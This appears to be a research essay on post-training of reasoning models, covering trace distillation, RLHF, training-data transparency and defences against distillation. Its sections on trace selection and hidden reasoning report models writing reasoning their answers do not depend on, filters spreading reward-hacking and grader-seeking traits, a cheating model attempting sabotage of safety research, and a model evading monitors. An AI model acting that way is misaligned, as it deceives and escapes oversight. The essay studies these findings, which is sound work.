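Part of the gain from trace training comes from the teacher's own reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 trained on traces from QwQ-32B and R1, and Nemotron-Cascade's programming traces came from R1-0528. On LiveCodeBench v6, the 14-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade scored 63.1 after SFT, 10 points below its teacher's 73.3, and 74.6 after reinforcement learning. SFT would probably have contributed less, and reinforcement learning more, if the teacher had been weaker. A stronger teacher might have brought the model past 73.3 with SFT alone.

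The choice of benchmarks puts preference training at a disadvantage, because few of them measure which response a judge prefers overall. Of the 17 scores in Ettinger and colleagues' table for the Olmo 3 Think model, only AlpacaEval does. Two of the 20 benchmarks for R1 and one of the 13 for Nemotron-Cascade also do. A 10-point gain on AlpacaEval would raise Olmo 3's average by 0.6 points, so averages make almost any improvement in general response quality look minor.

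The stages also use very different amounts of compute. DeepSeek-AI lists 101,000 GPU hours for training R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the SFT data and 41,000 for training R1. Creating the SFT data took only 3% of the total, but the cold-start traces came from R1-Zero, whose training took 20 times as many GPU hours. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute mainly because the model has to write so many responses. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, generating responses took about 14 times as much compute as learning from them.

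A good SFT stage can reduce the compute needed for the reinforcement learning that follows. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that after SFT, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needed only 50 steps of reinforcement learning to beat two methods that combine the stages, LUFFY and ReLIFT, on mathematics. SFT and those 50 steps together took $3.63 \times 10^{19}$ floating-point operations, compared with $6.65 \times 10^{19}$ and $8.76 \times 10^{19}$ for the other two methods.

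### The missing experiment

None of the three reports directly compares human-preference RLHF with training on selected traces. Olmo 3 Think was trained on synthetic preferences, R1's helpfulness comparisons came from another model, and Nemotron-Cascade received RLHF only after trace training.

A direct test would give two copies of one base model the same prompts and compute. Researchers would train the first with RLHF, using human comparisons of its responses, and the second with SFT on its own traces that a verifier accepted. Training each copy on its own text would remove the influence of a teacher model. Both copies should write traces, because Bhaskar and colleagues found that a model can gain from traces even when the reward stays the same.

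With only these two copies, the source of the signal and the method of update would change together. Two more would separate them:

| | Reinforcement learning | SFT on selected traces |
|---|---|---|
| **Human preference** | standard RLHF | traces the reward model scores highest |
| **Checked correctness** | RLVR | traces the verifier accepts |

Choosing the prompts is harder. Hurried raters may approve wrong answers to mathematics problems, as Wen and colleagues found, which would favour the verifier. Requests for advice or fiction usually give a verifier nothing to check. Researchers would have to run the comparison on checkable problems, report open-ended requests separately, and test every copy on both kinds of task with new human raters. The compute budget should include rejected samples and the reward model. The cost of human labour needs a separate line because it can't be converted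 into GPU hours.

*DeReason* (2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same problems in mathematics and general science. With enough data, SFT on responses from a moderately capable model did better. The researchers think that a small base model learns more from imitating decent solutions than from searching for its own. Neither method used human preferences, and the SFT responses came from another model.

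*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models with SFT and with RLVR, using five random seeds for each combination. SFT consistently did better for Llama and Gemma, and RLVR consistently did better for Qwen. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, far shorter than modern traces, but the result suggests that the missing experiment should be run on more than one model family. The study also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy, which would be a good way to separate the side effects of preference training from those of becoming more capable.

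A cheaper first step would be to repeat Olmo 3's DPO experiment with human comparisons. The model, prompts and responses are already public, so the main expense would be paying raters. Researchers would need pairs of responses closer in quality, though, because people would probably agree with most of the synthetic labels when one response came from a model 50 times larger than the other.

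## What trace training leaves out and what it passes on

Most stage-by-stage comparisons mainly test mathematics, code and knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues also tested other developers' small reasoning models on instruction following, chat and safety, and found that models with similar mathematics scores could differ widely on all three.

| Model | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
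|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3 7B | 57.2 | 68.0 | 51.7 | 24.0 | 31.6 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron 7B | 73.1 | 82.3 | 42.5 | 8.6 | 30.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 40.2 | 58.8 | 59.6 | 7.7 | 54.0 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, after SFT | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 | 43.9 | 65.8 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, final | 64.6 | 75.2 | 88.2 | 52.1 | 70.7 |

Guha and colleagues trained OpenThinker3 on 1.2 million traces in mathematics, code and science. It matches Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint in mathematics and programming, but its safety score is less than half as high. NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron has the best AIME score of these models and the worst scores for instruction following and safety.

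### Missing data or a weak method

Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint, whose post-training consisted only of imitating traces, already had 72% of the final model's lead over OpenThinker3 on IFEval, 71% on AlpacaEval and 87% on safety. Most of the gap therefore can't be due to a limitation of imitation itself, and the training data is a more likely cause. About 72% of Olmo 3's examples covered mathematics, science and code, while 16% were instructions with checkable constraints, 4% were ordinary conversations and 4% were safety prompts.

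The two models also had different starting points, so Ettinger and colleagues provide better evidence with their experiments on data mixtures. They fine-tuned an Olmo 2 checkpoint on 100,000 OpenThoughts examples, then repeated the training with up to 100,000 more examples from one other source.

| Training data | MATH | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts examples only | 74.6 | 35.4 | 19.0 | 35.7 |
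| With conversations | 74.0 | 28.7 | 38.5 | 48.8 |
| With constrained instructions | 74.5 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 70.4 |
| With safety prompts | 74.2 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 40.9 |
| With SYNTHETIC-2 (verified answers) | 82.0 | 39.6 | 26.9 | 53.4 |

Training on conversations doubled the AlpacaEval score, and training on constrained instructions nearly doubled the IFEval score, while mathematics scores barely changed. Chat, instruction and safety data each lowered the score on HumanEval, a programming test, by 4 to 10 points. Their effect on coding is still uncertain, because changes on MBPP, another programming test, ranged from −1.6 to +3.7 points.

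Each addition also made the training set larger. SYNTHETIC-2, which the team lists under mathematics, raised IFEval by 17.7 points, so some of the benefit of the other sources may come from more training on more varied problems. The published results for this experiment don't include a safety score, so the evidence that safety data makes these models safer comes from comparing finished models.

Including general data is not always enough. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the same 800,000 examples as R1, 22% of them general, yet it scored only 7.7 on AlpacaEval. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 26.2, and DeepSeek-AI reported 62.1 for its full-size model after SFT on this data. Different teams ran these tests, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the student's size and earlier training also matter.

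R1 wrote the responses in Olmo 3's safety and chat examples, and DeepSeek-AI had trained R1 with rewards for helpfulness and safety. SFT can copy behaviour that a teacher learned from such rewards, so a developer can benefit from preference training without collecting any comparisons. Later training can still improve that behaviour. The safety score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think rose from 64.8 after SFT to 68.8 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and 83.6 after 2,300.

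### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

Adding subjects to the training mixture doesn't help with faults that a correctness filter can't detect. For example, a model may settle on an answer before it starts reasoning and then write a trace that has no effect on it. Yu and colleagues looked for this with a measure called the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). They cut a trace off after each token and checked how likely the model then was to give its original answer:

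$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the original answer after the first $k$ of the trace's $T$ tokens. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with the given probabilities. It is 0 when the distributions are equal and at most about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

Suppose the model gives its answer with 90% probability after the full trace. If the probability was already 85% at the start and stayed there until the end, CIR is about 0.003. If it stayed at 10% until the last few tokens, CIR is about 0.37.

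Their other measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a trace makes sense by itself. The researchers deleted the answer from the trace and asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out, once with the original question and once without. SR is how often the two answers agree. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with some steps missing.

During RLVR, CIR fell on 19 of the team's 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In geometry, the model learned to write out the equations of lines and calculate where they crossed. On a matrix task, its accuracy could improve while its traces shrank to vague plans.

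A low CIR doesn't always mean the reasoning was useless. If the probability of the answer jumps from 10% to 90% a quarter of the way through, and the model spends the rest of the trace checking its work, CIR is only 0.09. The results of the models trained to answer directly are stronger evidence that the reasoning wasn't useful, because these models did at least as well, on average, on tasks where both measures were low.

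These experiments used reinforcement learning, but SFT on filtered traces has the same weakness if the filter checks only the answer. The student can learn to write reasoning that it doesn't use, which wastes tokens and misleads anyone who reads the trace to monitor the model.

Better traces can correct the problem. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to explain its solutions as if to a student, then fine-tuned the model on these explanations, without the final answers, before starting RLVR. The table gives approximate values at the end of training.

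| Expert traces used for SFT | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without expert traces and reached 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets of them. The researchers also tried adding CIR or SR to the reward, a method that needs no expert traces. Rewarding either measure generally improved both and kept accuracy about the same. A model could inflate its SR by copying the question into its trace, so they also scored the traces with paraphrases of the question removed, and SR still improved.

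### How selection spreads a trait

A correctness filter can make sound reasoning more common, but it also favours any other trait that goes along with right answers. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring this selection during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about why a trait spreads with quantities that researchers can test, and the team checked it on several training pipelines.

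The Price equation, an older result from evolutionary biology, is enough to show the basic effect. It divides change in a population into selection and transmission. As Frank's *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains, the change due to selection equals the covariance between a trait and fitness. For a correctness filter, a trace's fitness is 1 divided by the pass rate if its answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If a share $a$ of traces have the trait, filtering changes that share by

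$$\frac{a(1-a)(p_1-p_0)}{p}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the pass rates with and without the trait and $p$ is the overall pass rate.

Training on selected traces could pass on a tendency to think about the grader. Schoen, a researcher at Apollo, has described models in coding environments that reason about a "grader" and go looking for it. Suppose 10% of a model's traces contain such reasoning, and 60% of those pass, compared with 40% of the others. If only passing traces are kept, 14.3% of them will contain it. If each new model imitates the kept traces exactly and the pass rates stay the same, the odds of the trait grow 1.5-fold each round.

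| Share of traces with the trait at the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The starting share matters a great deal, and SFT before reinforcement learning helps set it. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of growth "rich-get-richer" and argues for studying a model's alignment before heavy reinforcement learning begins. In the example, cutting the starting share tenfold delays the trait's spread by about six rounds but doesn't stop it.

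Selecting correct traces can make a trait more common even if it doesn't help solve problems. Suppose a careless tone appears in 30% of traces for an easy problem with a pass rate of 0.9 and in 10% of traces for a hard one with a pass rate of 0.1, and doesn't affect success on either. If both problems are sampled equally, the tone appears in 20% of all traces but 28% of the correct ones, because more traces for the easy problem survive. Keeping the same number of correct traces per problem would bring the figure back to 20%. The imbalance wouldn't affect a student that fitted each problem separately, but in real models, training on one prompt affects responses to others.

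More varied training may favour general habits over narrow ones, because a trick for one kind of test helps only on that kind, while working out what earns reward could help on nearly every task. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, this reward-seeking can come to dominate even from a very low starting rate if the training is diverse enough. For real systems, this is still a hypothesis.

Bad habits can also affect behaviour outside the tasks where a model learned them. Researchers had found that GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned to write insecure code, gave malicious responses to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in other conditions too, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo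 and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. A model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but a general tendency to misbehave fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbance.

The effect can carry over to real work. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Owain Evans described an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks. When Anthropic then had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it attempted sabotage.

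### Traits in data that looks harmless

Developers can search traces for traits that appear in the text. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed responses that mentioned other model developers, as well as reasoning that reflected Chinese political values or contained too many Chinese characters. The teachers were Chinese models, so without this filtering a student could have learned to reproduce their stated identity or opinions along with their mathematical reasoning.

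Some traits can pass to a student without appearing in the text. In one 2025 experiment, Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers sometimes expressed a fondness for cats too. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a small Gemma model.

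A short calculation suggests how unrelated data could carry a trait when teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any prompt, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One small step of size $\eta$ towards the teacher's outputs, using squared error, changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

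$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

Whatever the prompt is about, the step can't point away from the teacher's change, but the overlap between the two may be too small to affect behaviour. The calculation also doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from a prompt, as in the cat example.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. If so, developers who update all of a model's weights have less reason to worry. The explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

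In current recipes, the teacher and student often share starting weights. They usually do in self-distillation and on-policy distillation, so subliminal transfer is more plausible there than when training on another company's traces. But the teacher in these cases is the developer's own model, so the developer can at least test it for unwanted traits before using it.

Other data has harmful effects that depend on its content but are hard to spot. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude could write fine-tuning examples that would misalign a small research model yet get past a monitor much like those Anthropic runs on its own training data. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the monitor, and the monitor is only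 one of Anthropic's defences. The result shows that such data exists, but it doesn't show that ordinary trace collection often produces it. A set limited to mathematics with checked answers also leaves less room for fiction than the general examples used to improve chat.

### Removing and containing bad habits

The simplest remedy for cheating is to discard the traces that contain it, as Microsoft AI did during self-distillation. This works only as well as the detector. In the earlier example, 10% of traces contained cheating. Suppose 8% contain an obvious form that a monitor always catches, and 2% contain a subtle form that it misses. The obvious form disappears after one round, but the subtle form still passes more often than honest work and makes up 56% of traces after ten rounds.

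In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar effect when developers penalise cheating during reinforcement learning. Their method, GRAFT, keeps the cases a monitor detects but confines what the model learns from them to a separate set of parameters, which the developers remove after training. In their experiments, this could also prevent cheating that the monitor missed, while the model still learned the intended task. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

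Developers can also change the prompts instead of removing the traces. Anthropic trained a model on demonstrations of cheating on tests, paired with prompts that asked for cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat on ordinary prompts. This is probably because the prompt already accounts for the behaviour, so training changes the model's defaults less. The technique is called inoculation prompting. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of papers from April 2026, reports that it suppresses emergent misalignment on standard tests, as do mixing in other data and fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless responses.

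Broader training on good behaviour has given mixed results. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness improved many measures of alignment. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with public models and their own synthetic data. After 100 steps of GRPO, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B improved in domains outside its training and became more resistant to prompts to adopt a harmful persona. Two newer models improved much less. The researchers suspect that their data wasn't good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve.

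In August 2026, Anthropic described AI agents that developed post-training methods to counter ten alignment failures, including deception and flattery. The best method improved safety scores while largely preserving capability, and also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The model remained safer in a separate audit based on long conversations, which is evidence that the agents had not merely trained it to do well on the original tests.

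## What developers publish and withhold about their training data

Researchers could measure what each training stage added to Olmo 3 and R1 because the developers published intermediate scores and, for Olmo 3, the data. The companies with the strongest models publish far less. They usually release a model with a system card, a long document mostly about safety tests, with a short passage on training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers training in two paragraphs. OpenAI writes that it trained the model on diverse, filtered datasets, and that its reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to think before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

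That description would fit both R1-Zero and R1, although only R1 was trained with SFT and preference rewards. The passage doesn't specify the algorithm, the source of reward, or whether OpenAI fine-tuned the model on selected traces.

### What the training-data summaries add

European law requires a second document, a public summary of training data, which gives a little more detail. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says it also uses specialised internal and third-party models, which it does not name, and that these may generate examples for reasoning, coding, instruction following and safety. The reasoning examples probably include traces, but OpenAI does not say so explicitly.

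Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, includes "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" in its description of the training text. This is direct evidence that preferences still had a role in training a leading model in July 2026. Anthropic doesn't specify how much of this data it used, or whether the preferences came from people or other models.

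The table compares these documents with the reports on MAI-Thinking-1 and Olmo 3. The GPT-6 Astra column covers the data summary and the training passage of the system card. The Claude column covers only the data summary, a form with no place for benchmark scores.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | MAI-Thinking-1 | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods named | reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning | SFT on its own traces, a variant of GRPO | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
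| Models that wrote synthetic data | three named, others unnamed | types of model only | earlier checkpoints, for traces | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, for SFT traces |
| Number of traces | not given | not given | about a million were enough for self-distillation | about 2.27 million SFT examples, all public |
| Filters for traces | not given | not given | correct answers, no degenerate reasoning | documented, including tests for code |
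| Human preference data | not mentioned | "preference data", source and amount not given | used for the reward model, vendors not named | none in the DPO stage |
| Scores by stage | not given | – | base model and finished model | after every stage |

Microsoft AI is much closer to the Allen Institute than to OpenAI or Anthropic in how much it explains. Outsiders still can't repeat its experiments because it has described the reasoning traces but not released them.

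Google's summaries are hard to find. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found 80 summaries across all developers and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none the researchers could find. Google made 14 of the 46, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, while Anthropic made six and OpenAI four. The list is preliminary, and some of the missing summaries may exist on pages that nobody has linked to. The lab says its largest difficulty is finding the summaries.

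The project grades each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. Gemini 3 Pro got C+ and C, GPT-6 Astra C+ and D+, and Claude Opus 5 C and D+. The best grades went to smaller developers such as the French company Pleias. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the law's aim as letting people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data, so the grades are only a rough guide to post-training.

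### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies this requirement to every stage from pretraining to post-training, and its section on synthetic data mentions distillation. The rules therefore cover traces sampled from a model.

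The European Commission requires developers to disclose very little about the reasoning traces they train on. A developer has to name any general-purpose model that generated the data if that model is on the market, and give some information about any other model it used. It doesn't have to state how many examples it kept, which problems they solved or how it filtered them. The Commission left out these details to protect trade secrets about how developers select data and train their models.

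Developers also report the total amount of text, but only as one of three ranges. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose the highest, more than 10 trillion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimated that R1's whole SFT dataset contained 6.4 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of that threshold. A company could train on a hundred times as many traces as DeepSeek-AI did and still report the same range.

Some summaries appear to fall short of even these modest requirements. The notice calls for the names of models, but Anthropic lists only kinds of model, such as large language models and speech-to-text models. OpenAI names three of its own models but none of the third-party ones, though at least some of those are presumably on the market.

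Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The EU's AI Office can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Accountability Lab cites press reports that the office is already investigating. Stricter enforcement would probably lead developers to name more teacher models, but it wouldn't make them disclose trace counts, filters or the share of preference data unless the Commission changed the template.

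### Preference data is no more open

Individual companies have sometimes published less about their training data over time. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported how many contractors compared responses for InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, how many responses they ranked at a time and how often they agreed. The training passage and data summary for GPT-6 Astra contain nothing comparable.

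Lambert has pointed out that no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the method its developers used to collect it. NVIDIA came fairly close with Nemotron-Cascade, since it trained the reward model partly on public human judgements. Olmo 3's preference pairs are also public, but no person compared the responses, so researchers can't use even the most thoroughly documented open model to find out what human preferences add.

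Microsoft AI trained a reward model on human comparisons alone. According to *Data Story*, an analysis by Kili Technology, which sells data-labelling tools, Microsoft AI's report names every tool but no data provider, including the vendors behind the preference data. Microsoft AI does name Surge as the partner whose professional raters compared the finished model with Claude, but Surge did not necessarily supply the training data.

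These details affect how to interpret the results. Wen and colleagues found that raters with a few minutes per answer approved many wrong ones. A reward model trained on hurried judgements could therefore favour very different answers from one trained on careful expert judgements, although "human preference data" could describe either set of judgements.

### Claims that are true but narrow

Microsoft AI says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 "without distillation from third-party models", and nothing in its technical report contradicts this. The company did train the model on traces from its own earlier checkpoints and specialists, which is distillation in the ordinary technical sense. The qualifier "third-party" makes the statement accurate, but a reader who misses it could conclude that the model never learned by imitating another model's text.

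The slogan that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited" makes this misreading more likely. Self-distillation avoids dependence on another company's design choices, because Microsoft AI also made the teacher and can inspect or retrain it. But as with any distillation, the student can still pick up the teacher's flaws.

A similar limit applies to synthetic data. Microsoft AI used no text generated by language models in pretraining, but people sometimes repeat this claim without specifying pretraining. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* states that both SFT and reinforcement learning used synthetic data. Kili Technology adds that Microsoft AI synthesised software problems and tool-use environments for reinforcement learning.

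The EU template also allows narrow answers. Developers state in one answer whether they trained the model on users' interactions with it, and in the next whether they used interactions with their other products and services. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI answered no to the first and yes to the second, since conversations in ChatGPT and Codex may be used for training unless users opt out. Readers learn little from the "no", because a model has few users before its release. Anthropic answered yes to both for Claude Opus 5 and added that it may also use data from its employees' work with internal versions.

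Even a broader promise not to distil would not rule out influence from other models. Lambert describes one indirect route in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. A developer uses a GPT model to write a first batch of synthetic data and trains a small data-processing model on it, for example one that converts PDFs to clean text. That small model then processes a large amount of data for later training. The final model isn't trained on any text written by GPT, but GPT still influenced its training data. Whether this counts as distillation depends on the definition, so a developer's claim to have avoided distillation means little unless it defines the term.

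### Why developers hide reasoning traces

OpenAI shows users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says companies that offer reasoning models typically hide the full trace.

Developers have a commercial reason to withhold reasoning traces. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that developers depend on having more capable models than their competitors, so helping a rival catch up would cost them more than they earn from the rival's usage. Traces are especially valuable to a rival because they contain working that doesn't appear in the final answer. CNAS cites Anthropic's figure of more than 16 million exchanges between three Chinese developers and Claude, and an estimate by Lambert that these exchanges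 contained 150 to 400 billion tokens.

CNAS's figures imply that an equal share for each developer would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, roughly 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion in R1's SFT data. That is still a lot of data, but it doesn't support CNAS's claim that each share would exceed R1's "by orders of magnitude". The estimate also covers whole exchanges, not only reasoning.

Developers also give a safety reason. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic warns that distillation can copy a model's capabilities without its safeguards. A model that refuses to help with an attack may still produce excellent traces on harmless problems, and a student trained on those traces learns the skill without learning to refuse. OpenThinker3's low safety score gives this some support, since the model learned only from traces in mathematics, code and science.

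In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an organised attempt to extract hidden reasoning from the company's models. OpenAI traced the attempt back to the first week of July and says the operators did not break its encryption or gain direct access to stored conversations. It attributed the core of the activity to people connected with a competitor, Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, but this is OpenAI's own assessment.

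### Exact traces against summaries

Two months later, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an experiment on how much the hidden part of a trace helps in training a student model. The teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, working on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model, one on the summaries users can see and the other on the exact traces. It then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers.

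The scores below come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, and are for the largest output budget tested, about 520,000 tokens. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers, and SEC-bench Pro also tests cybersecurity skill.

| Test | Training | Summaries | Exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | SFT | 13.9 | 20.3 |
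| ExploitBench | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | SFT | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | SFT, then reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 38.4 |

The exact traces helped on both tests, before and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI concludes that protecting traces limits the transfer of dangerous skills, even when the traces come from permitted work. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the result fits what Hwang and colleagues found earlier, that a student model did much worse when trained on traces that Claude had compressed.

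However, reinforcement learning raised the score of the student trained on summaries by 29 points on SEC-bench Pro, far more than the advantage of exact traces at either stage. That student finished with 80% of the score of the student trained on exact traces on that test, and 73% on ExploitBench. A rival with good verifiers and enough compute could therefore make up much of the difference without seeing the traces.

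The order reversed with a small budget of about 16,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0 on ExploitBench, and the student trained on exact traces scored 13.6. The second student probably scored lower because it had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. OpenAI says it is still testing other students and training procedures, so the size of the effect could change.

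Both companies report that their defences now work well. OpenAI measured how often automated attackers could extract the reasoning behind earlier answers, and the average success rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra at release to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic estimates that its defences cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%, though it calls the evidence early. The defences also affect legitimate customers. Anthropic required some developers to change their software, and it charges for requests that it blocks. It puts wrongly blocked requests at under 0.1%. OpenAI gave no such error rate, according to 日本時事新聞.

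### What users lose

When developers hide reasoning traces from rivals, they also hide them from customers. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O’Shei (2026) objects that users pay for these tokens and need to see them to follow what an AI agent is doing. O’Shei accepts that a trace isn't always reliable, but argues that it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions. Seeing it in time, O’Shei argues, can prevent a destructive action.

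The conflict is hard to avoid, because anyone who can read a full trace can also train on it. OpenAI has responded by doing more of the monitoring itself. It checks full traces when its staff use Astra-class models, and it has added a related monitoring system for customers who use GPT-6 Astra with tools. The monitoring protects customers from some failures, but OpenAI may not know what a customer wanted the agent to do, and the customer cannot independently check what the monitor missed.

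Full access might also help users less than O'Shei hopes. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its traces, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to attempt sabotage. Yu and colleagues found that some models write reasoning that barely affects their answers. Users who see only summaries face both problems, and they also can't tell what the summary left out.

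## What outsiders can infer without full disclosure

Companies that hide their reasoning traces and describe training in only two paragraphs still provide some evidence about post-training through the chips and data they buy, the models they release for anyone to test, and the access they occasionally give outside assessors. Most of this evidence is about how much post-training has grown, but a company can expand post-training many times over and still use human preferences.

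### Compute

Lambert cites an estimate that post-training rose from 5% to 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute between early 2024 and late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. The figures are secondhand, as Lambert credits the chart to SemiAnalysis by way of OfficeChai, a news site. They also depend on whose compute is counted. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers. Including that compute would raise the share for serving users and lower every training share.

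The fall in pretraining's share of compute from 67% to 7% doesn't show that either company cut back on pretraining. If the two companies' total compute grew tenfold over the period, pretraining would have used slightly more compute at the end than at the start, and post-training would have used 110 times as much.

The timing of growth in reinforcement learning spending is a poor guide to when trace training began. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis described this spending as generally small, especially compared with pretraining. If both that description and the chart are right, most of the growth came in the following 18 months, a period that began about nine months after OpenAI presented its reasoning model o1 in September 2024.

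The larger problem is that the 55% combines every post-training method. Sampling 16 responses to a problem takes the same compute whether the developer then runs GRPO on them or keeps the correct ones for SFT. Long tasks also dominate the total. Lambert reproduces a Microsoft AI chart of a million responses from one day of training. The median instruction-following task took 2 minutes, and the median software task took 93. With equal numbers of each, software would take up about 98% of the time. A company could therefore double its preference training on short conversations and hardly change its compute shares.

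Developers also use compute for work other than generating responses. Lambert notes that they rely heavily on language models as graders, and that OpenAI estimated that monitoring reasoning takes about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Failed and exploratory runs use additional compute. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the three companies it compared.

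The estimate is therefore decent evidence that reinforcement learning and sampling have grown enormously, but weak evidence about SFT on selected traces, which needs far less compute, as it did for R1.

SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came only from post-training and more reinforcement learning. If this is right, comparing those models would isolate the effect of post-training as a whole, though not of any one method. The comparison could also include the effect of mid-training, because a developer can add traces at that stage and still describe the base model as the same.

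### Purchases

Data purchases could in principle be better evidence of which method a developer uses, because different methods need different data, but most purchases have more than one possible use. Post-training creates plenty of demand for data. Epoch AI argues that developers can't scale up post-training quickly, partly because it needs a lot of high-quality data that takes time to design and collect.

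| What a developer buys | Most likely use | Other possible uses |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons of responses | training a reward model, or DPO | testing a finished model |
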